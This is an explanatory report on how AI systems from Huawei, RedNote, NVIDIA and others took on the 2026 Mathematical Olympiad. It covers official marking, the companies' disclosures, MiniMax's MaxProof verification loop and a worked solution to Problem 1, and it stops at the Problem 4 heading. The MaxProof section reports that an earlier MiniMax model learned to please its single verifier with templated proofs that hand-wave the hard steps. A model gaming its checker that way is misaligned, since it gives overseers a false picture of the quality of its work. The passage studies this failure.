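# The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and how AI systems solved them

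## The 2026 Olympiad and how AI entries were marked

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly mathematics contest for pre-university students. Each country may send up to six contestants, all under 20. Over two days, each contestant works alone on the same six problems and writes a proof for each. The 67th IMO took place in Shanghai in July 2026 and drew 666 contestants in 117 teams, according to the Mathematical Association of America's news release *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026).

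Seven contestants scored the maximum of 42 points. Two AI systems also scored 42, according to their companies: Celia, from the Chinese electronics company Huawei, and dots-note-3.0, from the Shanghai social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English). The news agency AFP reported the companies' claims in July. The significance of these scores depends on who marked the proofs and the conditions under which the systems wrote them.

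### The six problems

Contestants sat the first paper on 15 July and the second on 16 July, from 8:30 am to 1 pm. Each paper has three problems, each worth 7 points. The IMO's *Regulations* allow writing and drawing instruments in the room and forbid books, calculators, computers and phones. During the first half hour, contestants may send written questions to the Jury, which consists of a chair and the leaders of all the national teams.

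The Jury also chooses the problems. Every participating country except the host may propose up to six, which must be new to competitions and lie within pre-university mathematics. The host appoints a committee, which reduces the proposals to a shortlist. Team leaders first see the shortlist when they arrive, which in 2026 was on 10 July. From then until the end of the second paper, they may not communicate with their contestants. Problems 1 to 6 in 2026 came from Luxembourg, Ukraine, Russia, Switzerland, Latvia and Taiwan, in that order, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

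This secrecy is a large part of the contest's appeal to AI companies. Language models learn from text on the internet, so a good score on an old problem may partly reflect memory. *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金，第三题解法让冠军选手直呼优雅* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI on the NetEase portal, argues for entering the current year's contest on the grounds that nobody can train a model on unreleased problems. A new problem can still resemble an old one, however.

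By custom, each day's problems get harder, so Problems 1 and 4 are meant to be the easiest and Problems 3 and 6 the hardest. The Regulations do not require this order, and the Jury can misjudge difficulty. Evan Chen, who helped mark the 2024 and 2025 contests, gives an example in his blog post *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025). He wrote a full solution to Problem 3 of 2025 within an hour and concluded that it was far easier than the Jury had expected. He called Problem 6 of the same year "brutal".

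### Why markers read the whole proof

Many mathematics tests for AI compare a final number with an answer key. That method fails at the IMO, where markers award points for the argument. *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 (Synced), lists typical faults in proofs by language models: a proof that reads smoothly but rests on an unproven assumption, a step that holds in most cases but fails at a boundary, and a citation of a theorem that does not exist. A marker who looks only at the conclusion would miss all of these.

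Some problems have no answer to look up because the question already states the conclusion to be proved. Problem 6 of 2026, as worded in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2026), describes a sequence of integers and asks for a proof that positive integers $T$ and $L$ exist with $a_{n+T} = a_n + L$ for every $n$. Problem 5 does have an answer, since it asks for all functions that satisfy a pair of inequalities. But checking that a given function satisfies them is quick, and the hard part is ruling out all the others.

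### How coordinators arrive at a score

The IMO's host appoints mathematicians, called coordinators, to mark one problem each. They start before the contestants see the paper, by solving their problem themselves. The coordinators for each problem then meet to discuss the possible approaches and draw up a marking scheme, which lists the steps of a solution that earn each of the 7 points. The Jury must approve the scheme.

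The marking scheme is hard to write because it has to be finished before anyone has seen a contestant's script. In 2024 vEnhance worked on Problem 5, about a snail that has to cross a grid of hidden monsters, and his team took most of a day to write the first draft of the scheme. In 2025 his team spent a long time arguing over one deduction that, as far as he knows, no contestant made. The scheme also left out several partial arguments that contestants did make.

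After each paper, the leader and deputy leader of each team assess their own contestants' scripts, and the coordinators independently assess the same scripts against the marking scheme. Normally two coordinators then meet the leader and deputy leader to agree on a score. The leader translates where necessary and makes the best honest case for the contestant, while the coordinators try to treat every country alike. When they agree, both sides sign for the score. If they disagree, the case goes to the Problem Captain responsible for that problem, then to the Chief Coordinator, and as a last resort to the Jury for a decision. For the host country's contestants, the leaders of the country that proposed a problem mark the scripts on it, so Luxembourg's leaders marked China's scripts on Problem 1.

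Markers give partial credit according to the marking scheme, not their general impression of how far the contestant got. The official solution to the snail problem had an easier case and a harder one, and the scheme gave one point for the central idea of each, so a contestant could understand half of the problem and get only one point. vEnhance recalls that most scripts scored 0, 1 or 7. Scores in the middle of the range do occur, and one member of the British team in 2026 scored 7, 3, 1, 7, 7 and 1. But a 1 on a hard problem, whether for a contestant or an AI system, usually means that the marker found one idea from the scheme and nothing close to a proof.

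Medals depend on rank. At most half of the contestants receive one, unless two thirds of the Jury approve more. Golds, silvers and bronzes are awarded in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. In 2026, gold required 29 points, silver 23 and bronze 16. Four complete solutions earn 28 points, one short of gold. In 2025 the gold boundary was 35 points, or five complete solutions, so the score implied by a company's claim of "gold-medal level" depends on the year.

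### Earlier AI results

Google DeepMind had the first serious AI result in 2024, when its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, a silver-level score one point below gold. According to the company's account, quoted by the software developer Willison, people first translated the problems by hand into a formal language that a computer can check, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model both worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' 4.5-hour sessions. Each scored 35 of 42, and neither solved Problem 6. Five contestants got full marks that year. IMO judges certified Google's score, GDN Online reported, and Dawn carried a confirmation from the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar. Three former IMO medallists, rather than IMO judges, graded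 OpenAI's proofs, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025).

### What counts as an AI entry

A model is a trained neural network that produces text in response to text. Companies rarely enter a model on its own. They add a harness, which is software that calls the model many times, may give it tools such as a programming language, and selects which output to keep. The score of such an entry therefore measures the model and the harness together. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public description of an official 2026 entry, a system from the chip company NVIDIA that scored 30. Its harness collected 384 draft proofs of each problem in the first round. Models then scored every draft and listed its errors. If no draft passed, the harness sent the best ones back for repair, for at most eight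 rounds in all. The IMO's markers saw one proof per problem.

Official marking means marking that the IMO arranges. A company can also pay experts to mark its proofs, or use another model, and those marks may well be right. But NVIDIA's experience suggests some caution about using models as markers. Two separate sets of model judgments put its submission at about 32 points, while the official markers gave it 30, because both sets had credited proofs of Problems 3 and 6 that officially earned only one point each. There are many unofficial scores for 2026. For example, Deedy Das, an American investor, said on LinkedIn that four more systems had scored 42 when he gave them the problems himself.

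### The conditions for AI entries in 2026

Neither the General Regulations nor the Annual Regulations for 2026 contains a rule on AI entries. In its closing statement, the IMO (2026) congratulates the contestants and thanks the coordinators but does not mention AI. The public information about the conditions for AI entries comes from the companies and from journalists who spoke to them or read their statements.

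Huawei says the organisers of IMO 2026 specially invited it. Huawei is the only source for this claim, which appears in *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), a version of the company's announcement published by the Chinese financial news site 财讯网.

The accounts agree on timing. AFP reports that the companies received the problems only after the contestants had taken the exam and had to submit within a set time. The article on 网易, which reads like RedNote's own account, adds that this was done separately for each of the two days and that the teams submitted their answers as PDF files. Moshkov and colleagues report that NVIDIA had the same time limit as the contestants, 4.5 hours for each day's three problems. RedNote and Huawei probably had the same limit, but only NVIDIA gives the figure. The organisers sent the problems as LaTeX files, the format in which mathematicians typeset their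 papers, so, unlike in 2024, nobody had to translate them into a formal language.

Giving the companies the problems late protects the contestants, because no problem can leak to them from an AI laboratory. It does less to keep solutions from reaching the companies, since solutions begin to circulate once hundreds of students have left the exam hall. Chen's notes, which include solutions to the problems, are dated 17 July, the day after the second paper. A short deadline reduces the risk that entrants use such solutions but does not remove it. Moshkov and colleagues state that their system had no internet access, and there is no sign that any entrant took solutions from outside.

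RedNote says that "any form of human intervention was strictly prohibited" during the test, and that its staff only kept the system running. None of the accounts describes an IMO observer watching the companies' machines, so the ban seems to have relied on the entrants' honesty. Human contestants may not use even a calculator, but dots-note-3.0 could run Python code as it worked. NVIDIA's system used no tools, evidently by its makers' choice.

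There is better evidence for the marking itself. RedNote says that IMO markers from several countries judged the proofs by the contest's formal standards, and Moshkov and colleagues write that official IMO graders marked all of NVIDIA's submissions. The Chinese and American companies' accounts agree, and NVIDIA reports a lower score than its own estimate. This looks like an improvement on 2025. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, written after that contest, criticises the lack of a formal agreement on AI participation and the company representatives who went round the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot. It also explains that a real IMO score depends on confidential marking schemes, discussion among coordinators and the arguments of team leaders. It is unclear whether anyone acted as team leader for the AI entries in 2026.

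The closest thing to a certificate is a sentence from Dolinar that Huawei published: "The solutions from HUAWEI have achieved a perfect score of 42 points". It does not cover how Celia produced those solutions. Dolinar had said the year before that the IMO "cannot validate the methods" behind AI entries, including the amount of computing, any human involvement and whether the results could be reproduced. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, which quotes him, explains why the method matters for any comparison with contestants. A system that writes many proofs and submits the best is like a group of students who work separately and hand in only their strongest answer, and contestants would probably score higher too if the rules let them do that. NVIDIA's run took about 4,800 hours of computing on specialised chips across the six problems.

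That objection applies to the comparison with contestants, not to whether the proofs are correct. Any mathematician can check the proofs that companies have made public. RedNote has posted its proof of Problem 3, and NVIDIA has released all six of its submissions.

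## What Huawei and RedNote have disclosed about their systems

A correct proof does not show how a system found it, so outsiders depend on the companies' own descriptions. Neither Huawei nor RedNote is known to have published a technical report on the version of its system that it entered in Shanghai. RedNote has outlined its procedure through its AI laboratory's blog and Chinese technology journalists. Huawei has listed some general abilities of its system and little else. A month before the contest, another Chinese company, MiniMax, published a detailed account of a similar procedure, which makes RedNote's outline easier to understand.

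### dots-note-3.0: from problem file to proof

dots-note-3.0 read the original LaTeX files and reasoned in ordinary mathematical prose, 机器之心 reports. It did not use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, the proof is correct, provided that the formal statement matches the problem. Without Lean the system needed another way to catch its mistakes, so RedNote had the model review its own drafts.

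The procedure has three stages, called Proof, Verify and Refine. In the Proof stage, the model tries different approaches and writes several candidate proofs. In the Verify stage, it looks for missing conditions, jumps in logic and loose deductions, judges whether each argument is correct and complete, and suggests improvements. In the Refine stage, it reworks the faulty parts and combines the solutions from several rounds into one proof, which can then go back to the Verify stage.

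RedNote calls this cycle "recursive self-critique", as each round starts from the output of the previous one. The company considers it a precondition for recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could make themselves more capable. The contest is weak evidence for that idea, because the cycle improved the text of a proof, and no public account suggests that the model itself changed during the two days.

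字母榜's *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal iFeng, explains that the same model generated the proofs and reviewed them repeatedly through tool calls, which are requests to run a piece of software and return the result. ITBear's *小红书大模型dots-note-3.0 IMO满分摘金* (2026), an early trade press report, also describes a mixture of natural language and Python code.

Neither article explains what the Python programs computed. A program could list the first thousand terms of a sequence to help the model find a pattern, or test a conjectured equality in a geometry problem on random triangles. Such calculations can disprove a claim but rarely prove one.

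字母榜 also links the result to RedNote's training method, TEMPO, which is meant for tasks that can take a model tens of hours. In such tasks, a single reward at the end gives little indication of which steps helped. TEMPO divides the task into stages, and at the end of each one the model stops to estimate how much reward it can still expect from its current position. That estimate serves as a training signal before the task ends, and making it gives the model practice at judging its own work.

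This may well have helped at the IMO, but RedNote has published little evidence on TEMPO. Van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, found the main result in a chart caption, which reported an average score 31.5% above the starting model on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems have to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. The result came with no table, number of runs or measure of variation, and ARC-AGI-3 does not test proof writing.

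### The contest version and the August release

dots-note-3.0 belongs to a family of models called dots3. In July the note model was still in beta and was the lightest of the family, below two larger versions named jazz and aria, according to Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, a South China Morning Post report. RedNote said at the time that it would release dots-note-3.0 openly "in the near future".

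On 14 August the company released dots3-note Preview, with weights that anyone can download and use commercially. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. The Preview has 280 billion of them but uses only about 16 billion for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and for each token the model selects eight of these and adds one that it always uses. The computation needed to generate text is therefore closer to that of a 16-billion-parameter model, which matters for a procedure that writes and reviews many drafts. The Preview can also take in 512,000 tokens at once, enough for a long problem history with several proofs and their criticisms.

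RedNote's laboratory states that it scored 42 using a branch of dots3-note Preview with an internal harness built around it. A branch is a version that developers split off from a model and then train or alter separately, so its weights can differ from those of the main version. Someone who downloads the Preview gets neither the branch nor the harness. *小红书开源自研大模型dots3-note* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, says that dots-note-3.0 itself had become open source, but Van Weelie corrects this.

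RedNote has not said how far the branch's weights differ from the Preview's, so it is unclear how much that difference matters. There is better evidence about the effect of harnesses. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) tested three leading models on the 2025 problems. Selecting the best of 32 solutions gave scores between 21.4% and 38.1%. With a harness that checked and revised the solutions, the same models each solved five of the six problems. The Preview could likewise score well below 42 without a harness, even if its weights are close to those of the contest version.

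A technical report might have answered some of these questions. RedNote promised one within a week of the August release, covering the model's architecture, training and evaluation, but van Weelie notes that it had not appeared by 17 August. Later news coverage mentions neither the report nor a release of the contest version, though the report could have been published without press attention.

### Celia: a score with few details

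Huawei entered a specialised version of Celia, the assistant on its devices. In the version of its announcement on 财讯网, the company calls the entry a "competition agent". An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps and can use tools. According to 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, a report for the Chinese technology site IT168, Huawei optimised this agent for the contest and it is not a general-purpose model.

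The announcement credits Celia with progress in modelling complex problems, long chains of reasoning, coordinated use of tools, and strict verification, but does not explain any of them. 钟 gives a little more detail on the first three. The system converts a problem from natural language into a formal representation. It then reasons in many steps, during which it can go back to check intermediate results and call software for symbolic algebra or for drawing geometric figures.

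"Formal representation" could mean that Celia translated the problems into a language such as Lean and had a computer check the proofs, which would have made Huawei nearly certain they were correct before it submitted anything. It could also mean that Celia only made a structured list of each problem's variables and conditions, in which case the checking still depended on a model's judgment. 钟 cites no technical source that would settle the question. The published accounts do not explain how Celia got from a problem file to a proof that markers could read.

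The base model is even less certain. Daily News' *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score*, an unsigned online digest, names it as openPangu 2.0 Pro, Huawei's open-source model with 505 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active at a time. The digest adds that the model is optimised for Huawei's own Ascend chips and presents the score as a sign that advanced AI can run without NVIDIA hardware. Huawei's announcement does not name the model, and no technical document supports the digest, though its account is plausible because a company would normally enter its own model on its own chips. If the digest is right, both perfect scores came from models that use fewer than 20 billion parameters per token, and the companies may have compensated by using a lot of computing on each problem. Neither company has disclosed how much it used.

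The best-supported fact about Celia is its score of 42, which the IMO's president confirmed. No public technical document describes its problem modelling, reasoning engine, tools, verification or base model. Huawei also told 钟's outlet that it was already testing some of the technology in education and scientific computing, but gave no details.

### How a generate-check-revise loop works: the example of MaxProof

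RedNote's three stages form a generate-check-revise loop, in which a system writes drafts, looks for errors and repairs them until a draft passes. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop in full. MaxProof is separate from both contest entries. MiniMax built it around its own model, M3, and neither Huawei nor RedNote has said that its system follows the same design.

For each problem, M3 first writes 32 separate proofs. The same model, given different instructions, then acts as a verifier and checks each proof four times. Each check produces a score from 0 to 7 and a list of errors. For each proof, MaxProof keeps the lowest score and the criticism that came with it, plus a short summary of the proof's approach and main weakness.

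M3 then revises the proofs in rounds. MaxProof selects the four highest-scoring proofs, leaving out any that already have a 7 and avoiding pairs that begin with the same long passage, since these are probably near-copies. M3 revises each of the four in two ways, which MiniMax calls PATCH and REWRITE. In PATCH, it corrects the listed errors and keeps the rest of the argument. In REWRITE, it treats the errors as a sign that the approach is stuck and looks for a different one. In both cases, M3 can use the summaries of the other attempts to borrow ideas or avoid approaches that have already failed.

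MaxProof checks each of the eight new proofs four times and adds them to the collection. It stops when two proofs each have a lowest score of 7, or after ten rounds. A full run produces up to $32 + 10 \times 8 = 112$ proofs and 448 checks per problem. At the end, M3 compares the four highest-scoring proofs in pairs, voting three times per pair on which proof is more correct, and MaxProof submits the overall winner.

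Keeping the lowest score makes sense because a wrong proof that the verifier accepts may become the final answer, whereas rejecting a correct proof loses only one draft among many.

A simple calculation shows how much repeated checks can help. Suppose that a verifier passes a wrong proof 30% of the time. If its errors are independent from one check to the next, the chance that the proof passes four times in a row is

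$$0.3^4 = 0.0081,$$

or about 0.8%.

But the checks come from the same model reading the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose instead that one wrong proof in five contains a flaw that the verifier never detects, and that the other wrong proofs each pass a single check one time in eight. A wrong proof still passes one check 30% of the time, since $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125 = 0.3$. But about 20% of wrong proofs survive four checks, 25 times as many as under independence. More checks would hardly reduce this number, because nearly all the surviving proofs have undetectable flaws.

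The number of drafts matters too. Even at the optimistic rate of 0.8%, about 0.9 of 112 wrong proofs would pass all four checks on average, which is a good reason for MaxProof's rule that one perfect score is not enough to stop. Requiring four passes also rejects some correct proofs. A verifier that passes a correct proof 90% of the time will pass it four times in a row only 66% of the time. A system can tolerate losing a third of its correct proofs if it writes many drafts, but not if it writes only one or two.

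Chen and colleagues had seen a verifier fail badly when MiniMax trained an earlier model. MiniMax rewarded that model according to a single verifier's scores. The scores rose, but the model had partly learned to write proofs that scored well whether or not they were correct. Its proofs grew from about 3,500 characters to about 10,000, and more than 80% of them followed the same template. At the hard steps it wrote phrases such as "it can be shown". The researchers gave an independent judge 30 proofs that had received full marks from the verifier. The judge rated only 17% as correct, 50% as partly correct and 33% as incorrect. Four checks by the same verifier would not have removed many of the flawed proofs, since the model had adapted to that verifier's weaknesses.

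The 17% figure needs some caution. The judge was apparently another model, since the paper describes prompting it, and it made an elementary mistake in a verdict that MiniMax published to illustrate a verifier's error. The verdict concerned a proof for Problem 5 of the 2010 IMO, which starts with one coin in each of six boxes and asks whether certain moves can collect an enormous number of coins in the last box. The judge correctly objected that the proof asserted its main step without an argument. But it also marked the proof's answer, yes, as wrong, on the grounds that $2^5$ leaves the same remainder as $-1$ on division by 2011. This is false, since $2^5$ is 32, and the correct answer is yes.

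MiniMax later used three judges instead of one, and the loop built on its new model, M3, raised the model's scores. On the 2025 IMO problems, M3 scored 27 points with a single attempt and 35 with MaxProof. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has the same format, its score rose from 26 to 36. These are MiniMax's own scores, but expert reviewers agreed that every final proof given 7 points was complete and correct.

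It is unclear whether the verifier had reference solutions during the tests. Its instructions, as printed in the paper, include a place for one, but the formal description of the loop gives the verifier only the problem and the draft. No contest entrant would have a reference solution, so if the test runs included them, the results would overstate how well the loop works on a new problem.

On Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO, the best of the first 32 drafts scored 1 point, but M3 had a complete proof by the fourth round, after filling in an induction step it had only sketched. On Problem 6, no draft or revision scored above 0, because M3 never found a workable idea to revise. On Problem 2 of the American contest, a rewrite in the eighth round scored 6 points, but M3 chose a proof worth 2 in the final pairwise votes.

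The companies have not published comparable figures for the two systems with perfect scores:

| | MaxProof | dots-note-3.0 | Celia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | MiniMax-M3 | Branch of dots3-note Preview | Reportedly openPangu 2.0 Pro |
| First drafts per problem | 32 | Several, number undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Checks per draft | 4, with the lowest score kept | Number undisclosed | Undisclosed |
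| Revision | Repair and rewrite, up to 10 rounds | Repeated repair, number of rounds undisclosed | Reportedly goes back over intermediate results |
| Final proof | Winner of votes between pairs | Combines solutions from several rounds | Undisclosed |
| Outside tools | None described | Python | Reportedly algebra and drawing software |

MaxProof ends by choosing one of its existing proofs, while RedNote's system seems to merge several solutions in what 机器之心 describes as a Refine stage. Merging could save a good lemma from a failed draft, but it could also introduce an error where two arguments are joined, so the merged proof would need another check. The perfect score suggests that RedNote dealt with this problem, but it doesn't show how.

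### Which proofs are public

Of the twelve proofs behind Huawei's and RedNote's perfect scores, only RedNote's proof for Problem 3 seems to be public. 机器之心 links to a PDF of it. Huawei's announcement links to no proofs, and the company does not appear to have published any.

RedNote presumably chose Problem 3 because the proof was one of its best. ITBear quotes praise from two gold medallists of China's national olympiad. One, Liu Hanzuo (刘涵祚), called the proof correct, compact and natural, and placed it among the more elegant IMO solutions. These comments support the official mark on that problem, but they may not apply to the other five. A proof can earn 7 points and still be long, clumsy or heavy with calculation. Chen and colleagues say this of their own system, whose correct proofs of three fairly routine problems relied on exhaustive case analysis. The official marks are good evidence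 that the remaining eleven proofs are correct, but nobody outside the two companies can judge their style or compare their ideas with those of contestants. NVIDIA released its own six proofs, which suggests that there is no practical obstacle to publication.

### Which company was first

The press presented each company's result as the first perfect score by an AI system. 财讯网 published Huawei's announcement at 22:33 on 21 July, under a headline about the first agent in the world to solve the IMO problems with full marks. 钟 also dates the result to 21 July and says that Huawei was first. ITBear reported RedNote's score about 15 hours later, at 13:57 on 22 July, and that evening Richard Chen's article claimed in its headline that RedNote's model was the first.

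AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* dates Huawei's statement to Wednesday, 22 July. The article probably refers to a later statement, since the Chinese announcement was already online on Tuesday night. Based on the available dates, Huawei announced its perfect score first.

That is a small distinction, because both systems answered the same problems at the same Olympiad. AFP quotes RedNote as saying that "previously" no large language model had achieved a perfect score under the IMO's official judging. This is compatible with Huawei's result, since neither company had a perfect score before July 2026. But on 3 August, almost two weeks after Huawei's announcement, 机器之心 still called dots-note-3.0 the first AI model with an officially marked perfect score, and 字母榜 repeated the claim on 14 August. Both entries were models inside a harness, so calling Celia the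 first agent and dots-note-3.0 the first model does not reconcile the two companies' claims. No source gives the times when the markers finished each company's proofs, so there is no basis for saying that either system achieved the score first.

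## Problems 1 and 4: the opening problem of each day

Problems 1 and 4 both have proofs that need little more than school algebra. The proofs of these problems by Celia and dots-note-3.0 are not public.

Chen's notes give a short alternative solution to each problem. *Magenta* (2026), a paper on combining language models with the proof checker Lean, also includes full proofs by K2-Horizon-7B, a small model with about 7 billion parameters.

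### Problem 1: a blackboard of 2026 numbers

The greatest common divisor (gcd) of two positive integers is the largest integer that divides both. Their least common multiple (lcm) is the smallest positive integer divisible by both. For 12 and 18, the gcd is 6 and the lcm is 36.

In the International Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 Problems* (2026), Problem 1 starts with 2026 integers on a blackboard. All are greater than 1, and some may be equal. In each move, Confucius picks two numbers $m$ and $n$ from different places on the board, both greater than 1, and writes in their places

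$$\gcd(m,n)\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\operatorname{lcm}(m,n)}{\gcd(m,n)}.$$

From 12 and 18, for example, he gets 6 and 6. He continues as long as he can make a move. In part (a), contestants must prove that, whatever he picks, he has to stop after finitely many moves, with exactly one number $M$ greater than 1 left on the board. In part (b), they must prove that $M$ doesn't depend on his choices. Giancarlo Kerg proposed the problem.

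### Why Confucius has to stop

Let $g$ be the gcd of $m$ and $n$, and let $h$ be the other new number. The gcd and lcm of two numbers multiply to the product of the numbers, so $\operatorname{lcm}(m,n) = mn/g$. The two new numbers therefore have the product

$$gh = \operatorname{lcm}(m,n) = \frac{mn}{g}.$$

In other words, each move divides the product of the whole board by $g$.

If $g$ is greater than 1, the product falls. If $g$ is 1, the product stays the same, but Confucius has replaced $m$ and $n$ with 1 and $mn$, so the board has one fewer number above 1. That count never goes back up, because he can never pick a 1.

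The product is a positive integer, so it can fall only finitely many times. Each move changes only two numbers, both already above 1, so the count of numbers above 1 never rises. That count starts at 2026, so it can also fall only finitely many times. Every move lowers the product, the count, or both, so the process must end.

When the process ends, at most one number is above 1, because otherwise Confucius could make another move. Every move also leaves at least one number above 1. If $g$ is 1, the move creates $mn$, which is above 1, and otherwise $g$ itself is above 1. Exactly one number above 1 therefore remains, which completes part (a).

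### Three AI versions of the same argument

This is essentially Chen's argument, and AI systems have written versions of it that count differently. Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, reportedly used a single counter, the number of prime factors on the board plus the number of integers above 1. This counter falls with every move. If $g$ is 1, all the prime factors of $m$ and $n$ end up in $mn$, so their number stays the same while the count of integers above 1 falls by one. If $g$ is greater than 1, the board loses the prime factors of $g$, and the count of integers above 1 cannot rise.

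Repeated prime factors have to count separately, so 12, which is $2 \times 2 \times 3$, has three. Otherwise the argument would fail when Confucius turns 4 and 2 into 2 and 2, because both pairs contain two numbers above 1 and each number has 2 as its only prime factor.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reportedly used an ordered pair consisting of the product of the numbers on the board and the count of those above 1. The pairs follow dictionary order, in which the second entries matter only if the first entries are equal. Every move makes the pair smaller, because the product never rises and the count falls whenever the product stays the same. Pairs of positive integers cannot keep getting smaller forever.

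K2-Horizon-7B's proof uses the same two quantities but puts the count first, which makes it slightly longer. A proof that puts the product first only has to separate $g = 1$ from $g > 1$, while this one must also treat equal numbers separately. For example, Confucius turns 4 and 4 into 4 and 1, which lowers the count, but he turns 4 and 16 into 4 and 4, which does not.

Both orders work, and so does a sum, because neither quantity ever rises and at least one falls in every move. The single counter also directly limits the number of moves. If the numbers at the start have $F$ prime factors in total, the counter starts at $F + 2026$. It never drops below 2, because the board always has a number above 1 and that number has a prime factor. Confucius can therefore make at most $F + 2024$ moves. The problem does not ask for such a limit, so the single counter is more informative but not a better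 answer.

K2-Horizon-7B's proof must also show that the board never becomes all 1s. This holds because the count falls by at most one per move, and no move is possible once the count is 1. The proof cites an earlier lemma for the limit of one per move, but that lemma states only that the count never rises. The cases in the lemma's proof do cover the stronger claim, so the argument is correct and only the citation is imprecise. Lean would not catch this kind of error because it checks a formal translation of the proof, not the prose. The Magenta system therefore uses a larger model, K2-Horizon-375B, to compare the prose with the formal proof at the end.

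### Why the last number is always the same

Part (b) calls for an invariant, a quantity that stays the same under every allowed move. The gcd of the whole board, a natural candidate, can change. For example, one move turns a board of 4 and 8, whose gcd is 4, into 4 and 2, whose gcd is 2.

Prime exponents work better. Every integer above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order of the factors, and the exponent of a prime is the number of times it appears. The exponents of 2 in 4 and 8 are 2 and 3, since $4 = 2^2$ and $8 = 2^3$. If Confucius keeps going, the board and its exponents change as follows:

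$$(4,8) \to (4,2) \to (2,2) \to (2,1),$$
$$(2,3) \to (2,1) \to (1,1) \to (1,0).$$

The second line is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the gcd of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. The gcd of 2 and 3 is 1, so the last number on the board is $2^1 = 2$.

The general proof works with one prime $p$ at a time. Let $x$ and $y$ be the exponents of $p$ in the two numbers that Confucius picks, with $x \le y$. Then $p$ has exponent $x$ in their gcd and $y$ in their lcm, so it has exponent $y - x$ in the lcm divided by the gcd. The move therefore replaces $x$ and $y$ with $x$ and $y-x$.

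These two pairs have the same common divisors. If an integer $d$ divides both $x$ and $y$, it divides their difference $y - x$. Conversely, if $d$ divides both $x$ and $y - x$, it divides their sum $y$. The other 2024 exponents of $p$ do not change, so the gcd of all 2026 exponents stays the same.

Some exponents are 0, because $p$ does not divide every number on the board. Every positive integer divides 0, so zeros do not change the gcd of a list that contains a nonzero number. By convention, the gcd of a list of zeros is 0.

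At the end of the process, $M$ is the only number above 1. If $p$ has exponent $e$ in $M$, its exponents across the board are $e$ and 2025 zeros, and their gcd is $e$. The gcd has not changed since the start, so $e$ equals the gcd of the exponents of $p$ in the starting numbers $a_1, \dots, a_{2026}$. Let $e_p(a)$ stand for the exponent of $p$ in $a$. Then

$$M = \prod_p p^{\,\gcd(e_p(a_1),\,e_p(a_2),\,\dots,\,e_p(a_{2026}))},$$

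where the product runs over all primes that divide at least one starting number. The formula contains only the starting numbers, so Confucius's choices cannot affect $M$. Chen calls the process "essentially a 2026-number Euclidean algorithm", and K2-Horizon-7B uses the same invariant.

The formula also gives another proof that the board never becomes all 1s. Each starting number is greater than 1, so it has a prime factor. The gcd of that prime's exponents in the numbers on the board starts positive and stays positive, but it would be 0 if every number were 1.

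### The board 4, 16, 9 in two orders

The same rules apply to a board with three numbers, such as 4, 16 and 9. The exponents of 2 are 2, 4 and 0, with gcd 2. The exponents of 3 are 0, 0 and 2, also with gcd 2. The last number should therefore be $2^2 \times 3^2 = 36$.

Suppose Confucius starts with 4 and 16. Their gcd is 4 and their lcm is 16, so he writes 4 and 4. He then picks these two 4s and gets 4 and 1. The board is now 4, 1, 9. The gcd of 4 and 9 is 1 and their lcm is 36, so the last move gives 1, 1, 36.

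If he starts with 16 and 9 instead, he needs four moves:

| Numbers picked | Board after the move | Exponents of 2 | Exponents of 3 | Product | Numbers above 1 | Prime factors plus numbers above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 16, 9 | 2, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 2 | 576 | 3 | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| 16 and 9 | 4, 1, 144 | 2, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 2 | 576 | 2 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| 4 and 144 | 4, 1, 36 | 2, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 144 | 2 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
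| 4 and 36 | 4, 1, 9 | 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2 | 36 | 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 4 and 9 | 1, 1, 36 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 36 | 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

In every row, the exponents of 2 have gcd 2, and so do the exponents of 3. The single counter in the last column falls with each move. The product does not fall in the first and last moves, where the two numbers have no common factor, but the count of numbers above 1 does.

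Both orders pass through the board 4, 1, 9. By then Euclid's algorithm has finished for each prime, leaving each with one positive exponent, but the power of 2 and the power of 3 are in different numbers. The final move combines them into one number.

### Problem 4: cutting a paper triangle

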